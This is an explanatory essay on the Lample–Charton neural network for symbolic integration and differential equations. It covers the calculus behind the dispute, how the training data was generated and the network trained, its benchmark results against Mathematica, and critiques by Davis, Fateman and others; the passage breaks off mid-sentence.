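# Do neural networks that solve integrals and differential equations understand the mathematics?

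## What is in dispute, and the calculus needed to follow it

Symbolic integration is the task of finding a formula whose derivative is a given formula. Computer programs have long done this by following rules and algorithms that mathematicians wrote into them. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (2019), Guillaume Lample and François Charton, who worked in Facebook's AI research group in Paris, instead trained a neural network on millions of solved integrals and differential equations without giving it any rules of calculus. On their test problems, the network found more solutions than Mathematica, a leading commercial program.

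One reading of this result is that the network had learned some calculus. Facebook AI's announcement, *Using neural networks to solve advanced mathematics equations* (2020), described the system as using "symbolic reasoning" and compared it to the intuition of a person good at such problems, who sees a cosine in a function and expects a sine in its integral. The other reading is that the network had learned only what integrals look like. Quanta Magazine's *Symbolic Mathematics Finally Yields to Neural Networks* (May 2020) reported that unnamed critics thought the network did not really understand the mathematics and was "more of an exceptional guesser". The computer scientist Ernest Davis was harsher in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration* (2019), where he likened the network to the worst possible student in a calculus class.

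Charton told Quanta Magazine that integration is one of the most "pattern recognition-like" problems in mathematics, and a critic who calls the network a guesser is also describing pattern recognition. The two sides disagree about which patterns the network recognizes. A rule of calculus is a pattern that holds for every number and every function of the right form, whereas a regularity in a collection of examples may hold only within that collection.

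### Antiderivatives and elementary functions

The derivative of a function is its rate of change at each point. An antiderivative of a function f is any function whose derivative is f. Take f(x) = x·cos(x²). One antiderivative is ½·sin(x²), and differentiating confirms it. By the chain rule, the derivative of sin(x²) is the derivative of the outer function, cos(x²), times the derivative of the inner one, 2x. So the derivative of ½·sin(x²) is ½·cos(x²)·2x, and the ½ and the 2 cancel to leave x·cos(x²). Adding a constant does not change a derivative, so ½·sin(x²) + 5 would do just as well, and textbooks write the whole family as ½·sin(x²) + C. They also call it the integral of f, or the indefinite integral. (The definite integral, which gives the area under a curve between two points, plays no part in the dispute.)

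Mathematicians have an old saying, quoted in Quanta Magazine, that "differentiation is mechanics; integration is art." Differentiation has a rule for each way of combining formulas and a short table for the basic functions, so a program can differentiate any formula piece by piece. Integration has no comparable set of rules, and in particular no rule that gives the integral of a product from the integrals of its factors. Students instead learn methods, chiefly substitution, which undoes the chain rule, and integration by parts, which undoes the product rule, but neither always works. In the example above, substitution succeeds because x is half the derivative of x². Without that x, substitution fails, because cos(x²) by itself has no antiderivative among the usual functions.

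"The usual functions" are the elementary functions, meaning those built in finitely many steps from x and constants using arithmetic, powers and roots, exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions and their inverses. *Symbolic Integration Tutorial* (Bronstein, 1998) uses a shorter list, because complex numbers turn sines and cosines into exponentials. The derivative of an elementary function is always elementary, but the antiderivative often is not. The standard example is exp(x²), the number e raised to the power x². Some function has exp(x²) as its derivative, but no elementary formula expresses it.

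Churchill (2006), in *Liouville's Theorem on Integration in Terms of Elementary Functions*, proves this from a theorem that Joseph Liouville published in 1835, which says that an elementary antiderivative can contain only ingredients already present in the function, plus constant multiples of new logarithms. It follows that exp(x²) has an elementary antiderivative only if one has the form R(x)·exp(x²), where R is a polynomial or a quotient of polynomials. The derivative of R(x)·exp(x²) is (R′ + 2xR)·exp(x²), so R would have to satisfy R′ + 2xR = 1, which is impossible. If R is a polynomial, 2xR has a higher degree than R′, so the sum cannot equal 1. If R has a denominator that becomes zero somewhere, R′ grows faster near that point than 2xR does, so the two cannot cancel.

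It is hard to tell from a formula's appearance whether it has an elementary antiderivative. The function exp(x²) has none, but 2x·exp(x²) integrates to exp(x²). The function exp(√x) looks similar to exp(x²), but it has the elementary antiderivative 2(√x − 1)·exp(√x). Desmond (2026), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration*, mistakenly lists exp(√x) among the classical cases that have none.

Davis describes integration as a search through an enormous space for something that most of the time does not exist. Desmond quantified a restricted version of that claim. He listed every formula up to a fixed size for five sets of operations, differentiated each one, and counted how many of the derivatives were also on the list. At the largest sizes, 2.9 to 17.4 percent of the derivatives were on the list, with the highest shares for the sets that included the logarithm. The share of listed formulas that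 have an antiderivative on the list can be no larger than that. Some of the scarcity comes from the size limit, since a short formula may have an antiderivative too long to make the list.

### Three rules, and differential equations

Researchers later built tests of the network around three rules of integration:

- The constant rule: ∫ k dx = kx + C, for every number k.
- The power rule: ∫ xⁿ dx = xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1) + C, for every n except −1.
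- The sum rule: ∫ (f + g) dx = ∫ f dx + ∫ g dx.

The power rule excludes n = −1 because it would mean dividing by zero; the integral of 1/x is a logarithm. *Rules for Antiderivatives*, a set of McMaster University course notes, also gives the constant multiple rule, by which a constant multiplying a function also multiplies its integral. Together, these rules are enough to integrate any polynomial. For example, the integral of 6x² + 7 is 2x³ + 7x + C.

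A differential equation relates an unknown function y to its own derivatives, and a solution is a function that makes the equation true. Integration is the simplest case, the equation y′ = f(x). Lample and Charton give a harder example, xy′ − y + x = 0, with the solution y = x·log(c/x) for any constant c. Here y′ = log(c/x) − 1, so xy′ = x·log(c/x) − x, and the left side of the equation cancels to zero. The formula cx − x·log(x) describes the same family of solutions with the constant named differently, so a correct answer may not look like the expected one. This equation is first-order because its only derivative is y′. A second-order equation also contains y″, the derivative of y′. For example, y″ − y = 0 has the solutions c₁·eˣ + c₂·e⁻ˣ, which contain two constants.

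### Programs that integrate by rule

A computer algebra system, such as the commercial Mathematica and Maple or the free SymPy, manipulates formulas as symbols, where an ordinary calculator works with numbers. The theory behind these systems' integration routines is fairly recent. In 1916 the mathematician G. H. Hardy still thought there was "reason to suppose that no such method can be given" for deciding whether an elementary function has an elementary antiderivative. Bronstein recounts that Robert Risch proved him wrong. The Risch algorithm, presented in *The solution of the problem of integration in finite terms* (Risch, 1970), looks for an antiderivative of the restricted form that Liouville had identified. It either produces one or proves that no elementary antiderivative exists. This guarantee depends on being able to tell whether a complicated expression equals zero, and Davis cites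 a 1969 result by Daniel Richardson that no program can do this in every case.

A full description of the Risch algorithm takes more than 100 pages, and no system implements all of it. Mathematica, by Desmond's account, combines a partial version with pattern matching and lookup tables, while RUBI uses about 6,700 pattern-matching rules. Maple tries 13 integration methods in sequence until one succeeds (Barket, England and Gerhard, 2025, *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms*). So the conventional programs also rely on stored patterns, though people chose and vetted them.

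They also fail on some integrals with known answers. Desmond differentiated eˣ·√(x + e⁻ˣ) and gave the derivative to six systems, and none could recover the original function under any setting he tried. He adds that a person could guess the antiderivative with a little trial and error, and that modern large language models can find it too.

### How a transformer learns from examples

The Lample–Charton model has no such rules written into it. It is a transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, which takes in one sequence of symbols and produces another, one symbol at a time. *Int2Int* (Charton, 2025), a manual for software that trains such networks on mathematical problems, illustrates this with addition. The problem 12 + 23 becomes the sequence +, 1, 2, +, 2, 3, the answer 35 becomes +, 3, 5, and the network learns to "translate" the first into the second. For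 an integral, the input is the function and the output is its antiderivative.

What the network produces depends on its weights, millions or even billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. During training the experimenter feeds it problems in batches, together with their solutions. At each position in the solution the network assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next, given the problem x and the symbols y₁, y₂ and so on that precede it. Multiplying the probabilities of the right symbols gives the probability of the whole solution:

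p(solution | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A loss function turns this into a measure of error. The training program then works out which way to nudge each weight to make the right solutions slightly more probable, nudges it, and moves on to the next batch. The loss depends only on how probable the network made the symbols of the stored solution, and computing it never involves differentiating the network's answer. Any calculus that ends up in the weights is there because it helped to predict those symbols.

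To test whether a network has learned more than its training examples, experimenters use a held-out test set, which contains problems from the same generator that the network did not see in training. If no test problem is a near copy of a training problem, a high score shows that the network has done more than store individual answers. The network could still be relying on a shortcut that works on most of the problems the generator produces.

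A network can score well on new problems without having learned the general method, as an example in Charton's manual shows. After 300,000 training examples, a transformer trained to find the greatest common divisor of two integers got 8,323 of 10,000 test problems right, or 83 percent. The answer to every one of those was 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 20 or 40. These numbers all divide 1,000, and the network received its integers in base 1,000, where the last digit alone is enough to tell whether such a number divides an integer. The network was never right on the 1,670 pairs with other greatest common divisors, such as 3.

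Out-of-distribution problems, which differ from those the training generator tends to produce, are the harder test. They may be longer, contain larger numbers, or come from another source. Barket and colleagues, who train networks to choose among Maple's integration methods and leave the integrating to Maple, test on 70,000 held-out problems and, for the out-of-distribution test, on a separate collection from Maple's internal test suite. An earlier network of theirs beat Maple's own selection method on the held-out problems, but did so much worse on outside problems that they did not claim it was better overall. The Lample–Charton model showed a similar gap. A version trained on one generator's problems solved nearly all new problems from that generator but as few as 17 percent of those from another.

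### Why integration suits the dispute

Researchers first designed the transformer to translate between languages, where it is hard to judge whether an output is right. A sentence has many acceptable translations, and Lample and Charton point out that the usual automatic score, which measures overlap with a human translation, does not always agree with human judges. An integral is easier to check, because anyone can differentiate the proposed answer and compare the result with the original function. It can be hard to tell whether the difference between the two expressions is zero, but Davis considers the comparison reasonably straightforward in most practical cases.

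A correct answer doesn't show how the network arrived at it. But mathematicians can state their rules exactly, which nobody can do for the rule a fluent speaker follows in choosing a word, so we can work out beforehand how a solver that had a given rule would behave. *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (Welleck, West and colleagues, 2021) tests the Lample–Charton model this way. The constant rule has no exceptions, so a solver that has it should integrate every constant, including numbers it has never met. A solver that has the sum rule and can integrate two functions separately should be able to integrate their sum. Charton also saw a use for such tests. "We know how math works," he told Quanta Magazine, and he expected that finding out which mathematical problems networks solve and which they fail would help researchers learn how the networks work.

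## How the Lample–Charton model was trained and what it solved

A transformer takes in a row of symbols, but the meaning of a formula depends on more than the order of its symbols. In 2 + 3 × (5 + 2), convention puts the multiplication ahead of the first addition, and the parentheses put the second addition ahead of both. Lample and Charton made this structure explicit by treating every formula as a tree. Each operation is a branching point, and the things it acts on hang below it:

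```
  +
 / \
2   *
   / \
  3   +
     / \
    5   2
```

They then turned the tree into a sequence using prefix notation, which puts each operation before its operands. The example becomes + 2 * 3 + 5 2. Reading from left to right, we see that the first + adds 2 to the expression beginning with *, which multiplies 3 by the sum of 5 and 2. A prefix sequence needs no parentheses and corresponds to exactly one tree.

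The notation records a formula's form, not its value, so 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 have different sequences, as do √4·x and 2x. An integer is written as a sign followed by its digits, so 2354 takes up five symbols, and the network has to learn from examples how those digits behave as a number.

Prefix notation can also put an operation far from what it acts on. Kubota, Tokuoka and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses*, give the example (a + b) × c, which becomes × + a b c, with × and c at opposite ends. They suspected that this makes the structure hard to learn, so they tried feeding networks small pieces of the tree instead. The change made little difference. On their own 2,425 test functions, a transformer solved 97.48 percent with prefix notation and 97.73 percent with tree pieces. Their best single network, an older design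 called an LSTM, used prefix notation and solved 98.80 percent.

### Making millions of solved integrals

Training requires problems with known solutions, but a function chosen at random often has no elementary antiderivative. Lample and Charton therefore used three generators that produce problems together with their solutions, all starting from random formulas. Each formula applied up to 15 operators to x and nonzero integers from −5 to 5. The operators were drawn from the four arithmetic operations and 15 functions: the exponential, the logarithm, the square root, and the trigonometric and hyperbolic functions with their inverses.

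These ingredients allow 649 formulas with a single operator. Of these, 15 × 11 = 165 are of the kind sin(x) and 4 × 11 × 11 = 484 are of the kind x + 3. With up to 15 operators there are about 10³⁴ formulas. The largest training set for integrals held 40 million problems, so training could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

Lample and Charton's program weights its random choices so that every shape of tree with a given number of operators is equally likely. Trees with three two-sided operators, for example, come in five shapes. In two of them the left branch below the top operator is a bare number or variable, and in the other three it contains another operator. If the program chose between these two kinds of left branch with equal probability, each of the first two shapes would come up a quarter of the time and each of the other three only a sixth. Instead, it counts how many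 trees are possible after each choice and sets the probabilities to 2/5 and 3/5.

**Forward generation** takes a random function and uses SymPy to integrate it, discarding the function if SymPy fails. One resulting pair is arccos(x) and its integral, x·arccos(x) − √(1 − x²). Lample and Charton made 20 million pairs this way. The method is slow and can only produce integrals that SymPy can compute.

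**Backward generation** takes a random function, treats it as the answer, and differentiates it to get the problem. For example, the derivative of x + sin(x) + tan(x) is 1 + cos(x) + 1 + tan²(x), which simplifies to cos(x) + tan²(x) + 2. The generator stores the simplified derivative as the problem and the original function as its solution. Differentiation always works and is fast even for very long formulas, and this generator supplied 40 million problem-solution pairs. Facebook AI compared them to trapdoor problems, which are easy to make from the answer but hard to solve from the question.

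Backward generation rarely produces the simple-looking problems a calculus student meets. For example, the integral of x³·sin(x) is −x³·cos(x) + 3x²·sin(x) + 6x·cos(x) − 6·sin(x), a formula with 15 operators that a random generator would almost never come up with.

**By-parts generation** was meant to fill this gap without SymPy's help. It draws two random functions F and G, computes their derivatives f and g, and uses the formula for integration by parts:

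∫ F·g dx = F·G − ∫ f·G dx

If the collection already contains the integral of f·G, the formula gives the integral of F·g, and the generator adds F·g and its integral as a new pair. For example, the training data pairs x·(x + log x) with its integral, x²·(4x + 6·log x − 3)/12. The generator could reach this pair from F = x + log x and G = ½x². Then f = 1 + 1/x and g = x, so f·G = ½x² + ½x, whose integral is x³/6 + x²/4. Subtracting this from F·G = ½x²·(x + log x) gives the stored answer. This method produced 20 million pairs, bringing the total for integration to 80 million.

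Before training, a program simplified all the formulas, so that x + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 became x + 5 and log(eˣ⁺³) became x + 3. It also removed formulas with undefined parts, such as log(0).

### Making differential equations from their solutions

Lample and Charton again started from the solution when they generated differential equations. For example, they derived xy′ − y + x = 0 from its solution y = x·log(c/x), eliminating c so that the equation holds for every value of c.

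The first step is to solve for c. Dividing by x gives y/x = log(c/x), and taking exponentials gives

c = x·e^(y/x)

The second step is to differentiate both sides with respect to x, remembering that y depends on x. The left side is a constant, so its derivative is 0. By the product and chain rules, the right side gives

0 = e^(y/x)·(1 + y′ − y/x)

An exponential is never zero, so the expression in brackets must equal zero. Multiplying that expression by x gives the equation xy′ − y + x = 0, which goes into the training set with its solution.

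The method needs a formula that can be solved for c. Some formulas, such as c·log(x + c), cannot be solved for c in elementary functions, so the generator lets c appear only once in the tree. Every operation it uses has an inverse, and it can therefore isolate c by undoing the operations one at a time, starting from the outermost.

To produce a second-order equation, the generator started from a solution with two constants and applied the same procedure twice, eliminating one constant each time. For example, if y = c₁·eˣ + c₂·e⁻ˣ, solving for c₂ gives c₂ = y·eˣ − c₁·e²ˣ, and differentiating gives 0 = eˣ·(y′ + y) − 2c₁·e²ˣ. Solving that for c₁ gives c₁ = ½·e⁻ˣ·(y′ + y), and differentiating again gives 0 = ½·e⁻ˣ·(y″ − y), or y″ − y = 0. The second round works only if the intermediate equation can be solved for c₁. This was possible about half the time, and the generator skipped the other cases.

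The generators produced problems of very different shapes, as the average lengths (in symbols) show:

| Generator | Training pairs | Problem length | Solution length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 20 million | 19 | 50 |
| Backward | 40 million | 70 | 21 |
| By parts | 20 million | 18 | 26 |
| First-order equations | 40 million | 124 | 23 |
| Second-order equations | 40 million | 149 | 24 |

A network trained on forward problems scored poorly on backward problems, and vice versa. Lample and Charton attribute this to length, since forward problems are short and have long solutions, while backward problems are the reverse.

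### Training the network and choosing an answer

The network was an ordinary transformer of modest size, and Lample and Charton found that larger ones did no better. It represented each symbol by a list of 512 numbers and updated these lists in six layers. Each layer had eight attention heads, which let the network combine information from different positions in the sequence. Lample and Charton left out expressions of more than 512 symbols and trained on batches of 256 problems. They trained separate versions for integrals, for first-order equations and for second-order equations.

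During training, the network's target for the integral of cos(x) + tan²(x) + 2 is the sequence `+ x + sin x tan x`. After training, no target is supplied, so a separate procedure builds an answer from the network's probabilities.

Greedy decoding, the simplest such procedure, takes the most probable symbol at each position. It can miss the most probable answer. Suppose the network gives + a probability of 0.5 as the first symbol and * a probability of 0.4, and the most probable continuation has a probability of 0.5 after + and 0.9 after *. The best answer beginning with + then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the best one beginning with * has 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Greedy decoding picks + first, so it never finds the more probable answer.

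Beam search avoids committing so early. It keeps the k most probable partial answers, extends each by every possible symbol, and again keeps the best k. With k = 2, the search in this example would keep both beginnings and end with both answers. An answer's probability is the product of its symbols' probabilities, so longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. Lample and Charton corrected for this by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the answer's length. They used beams of 1, 10 and 50, where a beam of 1 is greedy decoding. Nothing forced the network to produce a well-formed formula, but it almost always did, and they counted the rare malformed sequence as a wrong answer.

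SymPy then checked the candidates. For an integral, it differentiated each one and compared the result with the original function. In the example above, sin(x) + x + sin(x)/cos(x) would pass, although it doesn't match the stored solution symbol for symbol. For a differential equation, SymPy compared the candidate with the stored solution and, if they differed, substituted the candidate into the equation. The substitution was necessary because a valid answer may name its constant differently.

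A problem counted as solved if any of the k candidates passed. A score with 50 candidates is therefore the share of problems for which at least one of the network's candidates was correct, and SymPy identified the correct one.

### Accuracy on new problems

Lample and Charton tested each version on 5,000 held-out problems from the same generator as its training problems. They reported these percentages in 2019:

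| Candidates | Integrals, forward | Integrals, backward | Integrals, by parts | First-order equations | Second-order equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 93.6 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 77.6 | 43.0 |
| 10 | 95.6 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 90.5 | 73.0 |
| 50 | 96.2 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 94.0 | 81.2 |

The three columns for integrals show results for three versions of the network, one trained only on forward problems, one only on backward problems, and one on both backward and by-parts problems. A single version trained on all three kinds scored 89.1, 98.1 and 97.2 percent on them with greedy decoding, so one network could handle all three, though it did worse on forward problems than the version trained on them alone.

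On integrals, the network's first answer was usually right, and extra candidates added only a few points. Allowing 50 candidates instead of one nearly doubled the score on second-order equations. Lample and Charton relate this to the larger number of equivalent solutions these equations have. If the network divides its probability among many correct versions of an answer, a wrong answer can get a higher probability than any one of them.

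These scores have held up on the kind of problem originally tested. Moreno Arcas (2026), in *Func-JEPA*, re-ran the released network trained on all three kinds of integral, using ten candidates. It solved between 97.5 and 99.5 percent of samples from the original test sets. It did much worse on problems from elsewhere, solving 56.5 percent of 92 problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest, and 28.0 percent of 200 problems from the test suite of RUBI, a rule-based system.

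### The comparison with Mathematica

The comparison that drew public attention used a smaller test. Running commercial systems on all 5,000 problems would have taken too long, so Lample and Charton drew 500 of each kind. For integrals they used backward problems, because SymPy had already solved every forward problem when it generated them. They gave Mathematica 30 seconds per problem. A system also failed if its answer still contained an integral or used functions beyond the elementary ones. These are the percentages solved:

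| Solver | Integrals | First-order equations | Second-order equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematica 12 | 84.0 | 77.2 | 61.6 |
| Maple 2019 | 67.4 | not reported | not reported |
| Matlab R2019a | 65.2 | not reported | not reported |
| Lample–Charton model, greedy | 98.4 | 81.2 | 40.8 |
| Lample–Charton model, 10 candidates | 99.6 | 94.0 | 73.2 |
| Lample–Charton model, 50 candidates | 99.6 | 97.0 | 81.0 |

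Lample and Charton write that their model significantly outperformed Mathematica on all three tasks. With a single attempt at each problem, this holds for integrals, but the model led by only four points on first-order equations and trailed by about 21 on second-order equations. It overtook Mathematica on second-order equations when allowed ten candidate answers.

The time limit had little effect on Mathematica's score for integrals. With a limit of 30 seconds, it solved 84.0 percent, failed on 12.8 percent and ran out of time on 3.2 percent. With three minutes, it solved 84.6 percent and ran out of time on 1.6 percent, so even unlimited time could not have raised its score above 86.2 percent. The model typically answered within a second. Barket and colleagues object that the comparison treats running out of time the same as giving a wrong answer, and that only the neural network gave wrong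 answers.

Among the integrals that the model solved with greedy decoding and Mathematica did not solve is this one:

(16x³ − 42x² + 2x) / √(−16x⁸ + 112x⁷ − 204x⁶ + 28x⁵ − x⁴ + 1)

The answer is arcsin(4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²). The derivative of arcsin(u) is u′/√(1 − u²), and here u = 4x⁴ − 14x³ + x². The numerator is u′, and the long polynomial under the root is 1 − u² multiplied out, which hides the square. When Lample and Charton gave Mathematica the same problem with the polynomial written as 1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)², it found the answer.

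Cases like this had led Lample and Charton to expect neural networks to do well at integration. Their example was y·y′/√(y² + 1), whose integral is √(y² + 1). This form is easy to spot when y is short and harder to spot as y grows. Backward generation produces many such disguised derivatives because it differentiates a formula and then simplifies the result. The integers in the initial random formula range from −5 to 5, but differentiation and simplification can produce coefficients as large as 204.

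The solvers rank differently on other collections of problems. Mathematica solved 98.30 percent of the test functions that Kubota and colleagues made by multiplying elementary functions. SymPy solved only 30 percent of Lample and Charton's backward test problems. But when Moreno Arcas tested 300 other integrals, many with larger coefficients, SymPy solved 99.3 percent and the Lample–Charton model solved 68.7 percent. On 30 harder integrals that require substitution or integration by parts, SymPy solved all 30 and the model solved 27.

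### Ten ways to write one answer

The finding that puzzled Lample and Charton most came from looking at a whole list of candidates. They gave the network the first-order equation

162x·log(x)·y′ + 2y³·log(x)² − 81y·log(x) + 81y = 0

and kept the ten answers that beam search ranked highest. All ten were valid solutions. The top one was

y = 9·√x·√(1/log(x)) / √(c + 2x)

and others included

y = 9·√x / √(c·log(x) + 2x·log(x))

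y = 9 / √(c·log(x)/x + 2·log(x))

y = 9·√2·√x / (2·√(c + x)·√log(x))

The first two of these three rearrange the top answer. The third matches it with the constant 2c in place of c, because moving √2 inside the root turns √(c + x) into √(2c + 2x).

The network also gave these answers high probabilities, averaging about 95 percent per symbol for the top answer and about 79 percent for the tenth.

Lample and Charton called this ability "very intriguing" because they had not trained the network for it. Each training problem came with only one solution, and nothing in the training indicated that 1/√log(x) and √(1/log(x)) are equal, or that 2c can replace c as an arbitrary constant. One could take the result as a sign that the network represents the solution itself, independently of how it is written.

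The network could also have produced these equivalent answers without recognizing that they are equal. The tidying program did not reduce every formula to one standard form, so the millions of stored solutions may contain √(1/log(x)) in one place and 1/√log(x) in another. A network that had learned how often each form occurs in answers to similar problems would assign probability to both. The ten answers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and they come from one equation.

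The lists for other equations were often less uniform. For at least 38 percent of the 5,000 second-order problems, the greedy answer was wrong but the 50-candidate search found a correct one.

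## Davis's argument that the model is like the worst possible student

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, posted his review of Lample and Charton's paper on 12 December 2019. The code was not yet public. Four days later, Dima Pasechnik noted in a discussion among developers of the computer algebra system Sage that Lample and Charton had posted a preprint but "no source code" (*Machine Learning people apparently built a symbolic integrator*, Pasechnik, 2019). Davis ran no experiments and worked from the paper and what Charton told him privately.

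In his first version, Davis concluded that the system was no "triumph of deep learning methods over symbolic methods". He posted a revision the next day with a milder abstract, which says that the claim to outperform Mathematica "needs to be very much qualified". The review makes five claims that need separate treatment:

- Lample and Charton compared the systems on a narrow range of problems that suited their network.
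- They did not test problems that need simplifying before anyone can integrate them.
- The network always gives an answer, even when no elementary antiderivative exists.
- The system depends on conventional symbolic software.
- The network has no understanding of what an integral, a function or a number is.

Davis supports his claims about the comparison and the system with examples and details of the design. He writes that the claim about understanding "goes without saying".

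### The test that Mathematica lost

Mathematica and the network were compared on 500 backward problems, which tend to be long and have short answers. The problems also contain a single variable, start from integers no larger than 5, and always have an elementary answer. Davis objects that a win on such problems is weak evidence about integration in general.

Richard Fateman, a computer algebra specialist at Berkeley, had already raised a similar objection after reading an anonymous draft. In a message to users of the computer algebra system Maxima, Fateman (2019) called the test set "rather artificial" and guessed that the network would score about 0 percent on the collections that people normally use to compare such systems. His guess was too pessimistic. Moreno Arcas measured 28.0 percent on RUBI problems, which is low but well above zero.

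Fateman explained in Pasechnik's thread why backward problems are hard for conventional systems. The derivative of a random formula is usually a sum, and most systems integrate a sum one term at a time. His example starts from exp(−x³)/x⁴, whose derivative is

−3·exp(−x³)/x² − 4·exp(−x³)/x⁵

Neither term has an elementary antiderivative, although the sum does. A program that integrates the terms separately therefore has no elementary route to the answer. Maxima returned a combination of two incomplete gamma functions, which are not elementary. Fateman checked numerically that this combination equals exp(−x³)/x⁴, so Maxima's answer was correct.

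Lample and Charton would have marked an answer like that as a failure, because they required elementary functions. Mathematica did not solve 80 of the integrals within 30 seconds, and it ran out of time on 16 of those. The other 64 include both those where it found nothing and those it answered with special functions, but Lample and Charton do not say how many there were of each. Some of Mathematica's "failures" may therefore have been correct integrals in an unwanted form. Even so, exp(−x³)/x⁴ is a much better answer than two gamma functions, and finding it is useful.

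Other symbolic systems do better than Mathematica on some of the paper's examples. In *the facebook integral*, Brent Baccala demonstrated on video that two free systems can solve the arcsine integral that Mathematica missed. Axiom solved it directly, while Sage needed guidance from a user who knew the Risch algorithm. These results cover only a few chosen integrals, and nobody in the thread ran Axiom on all 500 problems, but they show that Mathematica's failures are not always failures of symbolic methods in general.

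Roger Germundsson, who heads research and development at Wolfram, the maker of Mathematica, also objected to the comparison. He told Quanta Magazine that Lample and Charton had used only Mathematica's standard commands for integrals and differential equations, although it offers hundreds of other solving tools. He called the training data "a thin slice of possible expressions", since it had one variable and no special functions. Germundsson has a commercial interest, but Lample and Charton's description of their data confirms these limits.

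Physicists and engineers often use special functions. The function log(1 − x)/x, one of Davis's examples, has no elementary antiderivative, and Mathematica expresses its integral with a special function called the dilogarithm. Davis also gives the equation x²y″ + xy′ + (x² − 16)y = 0, whose solutions are Bessel functions. The Lample–Charton model has no symbols for these functions, so it cannot write the answers.

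Lample and Charton told Quanta Magazine that very simple modifications would let a future version handle such functions. This is plausible for the training data. For example, the error function, erf, which is important in statistics, has the derivative (2/√π)·exp(−x²). Backward generation needs only this rule and a new symbol to produce problems whose answers contain erf. Barket and colleagues have since extended Lample and Charton's three generators, and three newer ones, to special functions. But their networks only choose which of Maple's methods to apply, so their work doesn't show how well a network would learn to write such integrals itself.

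A month after Davis's review, Facebook AI announced the system without addressing his reservations about the test, though it acknowledged that the system handled only one variable. It claimed "significantly more speed and accuracy" than Maple, Mathematica and Matlab, and wrote that the other systems "took several minutes to find a solution". Lample and Charton's own measurements contradict that remark about speed, since Mathematica solved 77.8 percent of the integrals within five seconds and longer time limits added only about seven percentage points. In the abstract they presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2020, Lample and Charton still wrote that their results "outperform commercial Computer Algebra Systems".

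Barket and colleagues, one of whom works for the maker of Maple, made their objection about timeouts and wrong answers in 2025. An appendix to Lample and Charton's paper separates Mathematica's timeouts from its other failures, but the main comparison reports only the share of problems solved. With greedy decoding, the network missed 8 of the 500 integrals and Mathematica missed 80. When Mathematica fails, the user can see the failure, whereas the network's wrong formula looks just like a right one until someone differentiates it. For anyone using the network without a checker, 8 undetected errors could be worse than 80 visible failures. Barket and colleagues still call it "an impressive feat" to have trained a network that solves problems beyond the conventional systems.

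### A function equal to 1

Davis's best example of an untested problem is

sin²(e^(eˣ)) + cos²(e^(eˣ))

Since sin²(u) + cos²(u) = 1 for any u, the whole expression equals 1 and its integral is x + C. A student who remembers the identity can solve the problem in one line. Without it, the student would be stuck, because neither term has an elementary antiderivative. Rewriting sin²(u) as (1 − cos(2u))/2 still leaves cos(2e^(eˣ)) to integrate, which has no elementary antiderivative either.

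Lample and Charton's data could not have taught the network to handle this, because their cleaning program would have replaced cos²(x) + sin²(x) with 1 before training, to use their own example. The test problems went through the same program, so the network's scores don't measure how well it handles unsimplified problems. Charton confirmed to Davis that the network does not simplify expressions in this way. Davis did not test the network on the expression, but anyone with the trained network can easily test his claim by using a few identities to rewrite a simple function in a more complicated form and checking the output.

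The network can handle some other problems whose form hides a simplification, such as the arcsine integral with its polynomial multiplied out, because its training data contains expanded polynomials of this kind. Mathematica failed on that integral until Lample and Charton rewrote it. So Mathematica, too, can fail on a problem because of how it is written, and a missed simplification is weak evidence of a defect specific to neural networks.

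Fateman pointed out that a programmer could write a general rule for integrals like the arcsine one without much difficulty. The rule would integrate the polynomial in the numerator to get y, then give the answer arcsin(y) if the expression under the root equals 1 − y². It works for every polynomial y. Fateman thought it "somewhat unlikely" that the network had arrived at the same generalization, even from 80 million examples, and asked whether it would integrate other problems of the same form. His question bears more directly on what the network has learned than Davis's example does, because it concerns a type of problem the network had seen.

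A simplifier placed in front of the network would deal with many of Davis's examples but, as Davis notes, it would also make the system more dependent on conventional software. No single simplified form suits every problem either. Mathematica needed the polynomial left unexpanded, while other problems become easier after expansion. Tim Daly, the lead developer of Axiom, wrote to Lample and Charton in July 2020 that simplification is "very hard, and not well defined". He suggested training a network to do it, using the many equivalent answers that beam search produces.

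### An answer to every problem

Asked to integrate exp(x²), which has no elementary antiderivative, the Lample–Charton model will still write a formula. This follows from its design, because every training problem came with a solution, the network has no symbol meaning "no elementary antiderivative exists", and beam search with ten candidates always returns ten.

SymPy would reject all ten candidates. It would also do so if an antiderivative existed and the network had missed it, so the user could not tell whether one existed. The Risch algorithm can tell these cases apart. Lample and Charton's test did not measure this ability, since every problem in it had an answer. If most functions have no elementary antiderivative, as Davis argues, the test left out the more common case.

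One could add the missing symbol and train the network on functions that have no elementary antiderivative. But the labels would have to come from a program that can prove that none exists, so this remedy also depends on symbolic software. The network's output of "none" would still be a prediction, and nobody could check it by differentiating.

Frédéric Gibou, a mathematician at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who has studied neural networks for solving differential equations, told Quanta Magazine that users need to be confident a method will "work all the time, and not just on some chosen problems". Barket and colleagues note that people choose computer algebra systems for guaranteed exact results, sometimes in safety-critical work, so even a network with 99 percent accuracy would not be a suitable replacement. A checker removes much of this worry by keeping wrong formulas from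 reaching the user. The system still sometimes finds no answer, as does Mathematica. Gibou and Germundsson both expected neural networks to become part of future symbolic solvers.

### The dependence on symbolic software

SymPy integrated the forward problems, simplified the training formulas, and checked the network's answers. Lample and Charton acknowledge the checking in their conclusion, where they write that the validity of a solution "is not provided by the model". They also suggest that conventional systems might benefit from neural components. This position is more modest than their abstract's and close to the qualified verdict in Davis's revised abstract.

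Davis's phrase "entirely dependent" is accurate for the system as a whole, but the network depends on different programs for different things. Generating the backward and by-parts training problems required only a program that can differentiate and one that can simplify, not one that can integrate. The network trained on those problems still solved nearly all new backward problems.

Even the network trained only on integrals that SymPy had solved could do some that SymPy couldn't. One of these is

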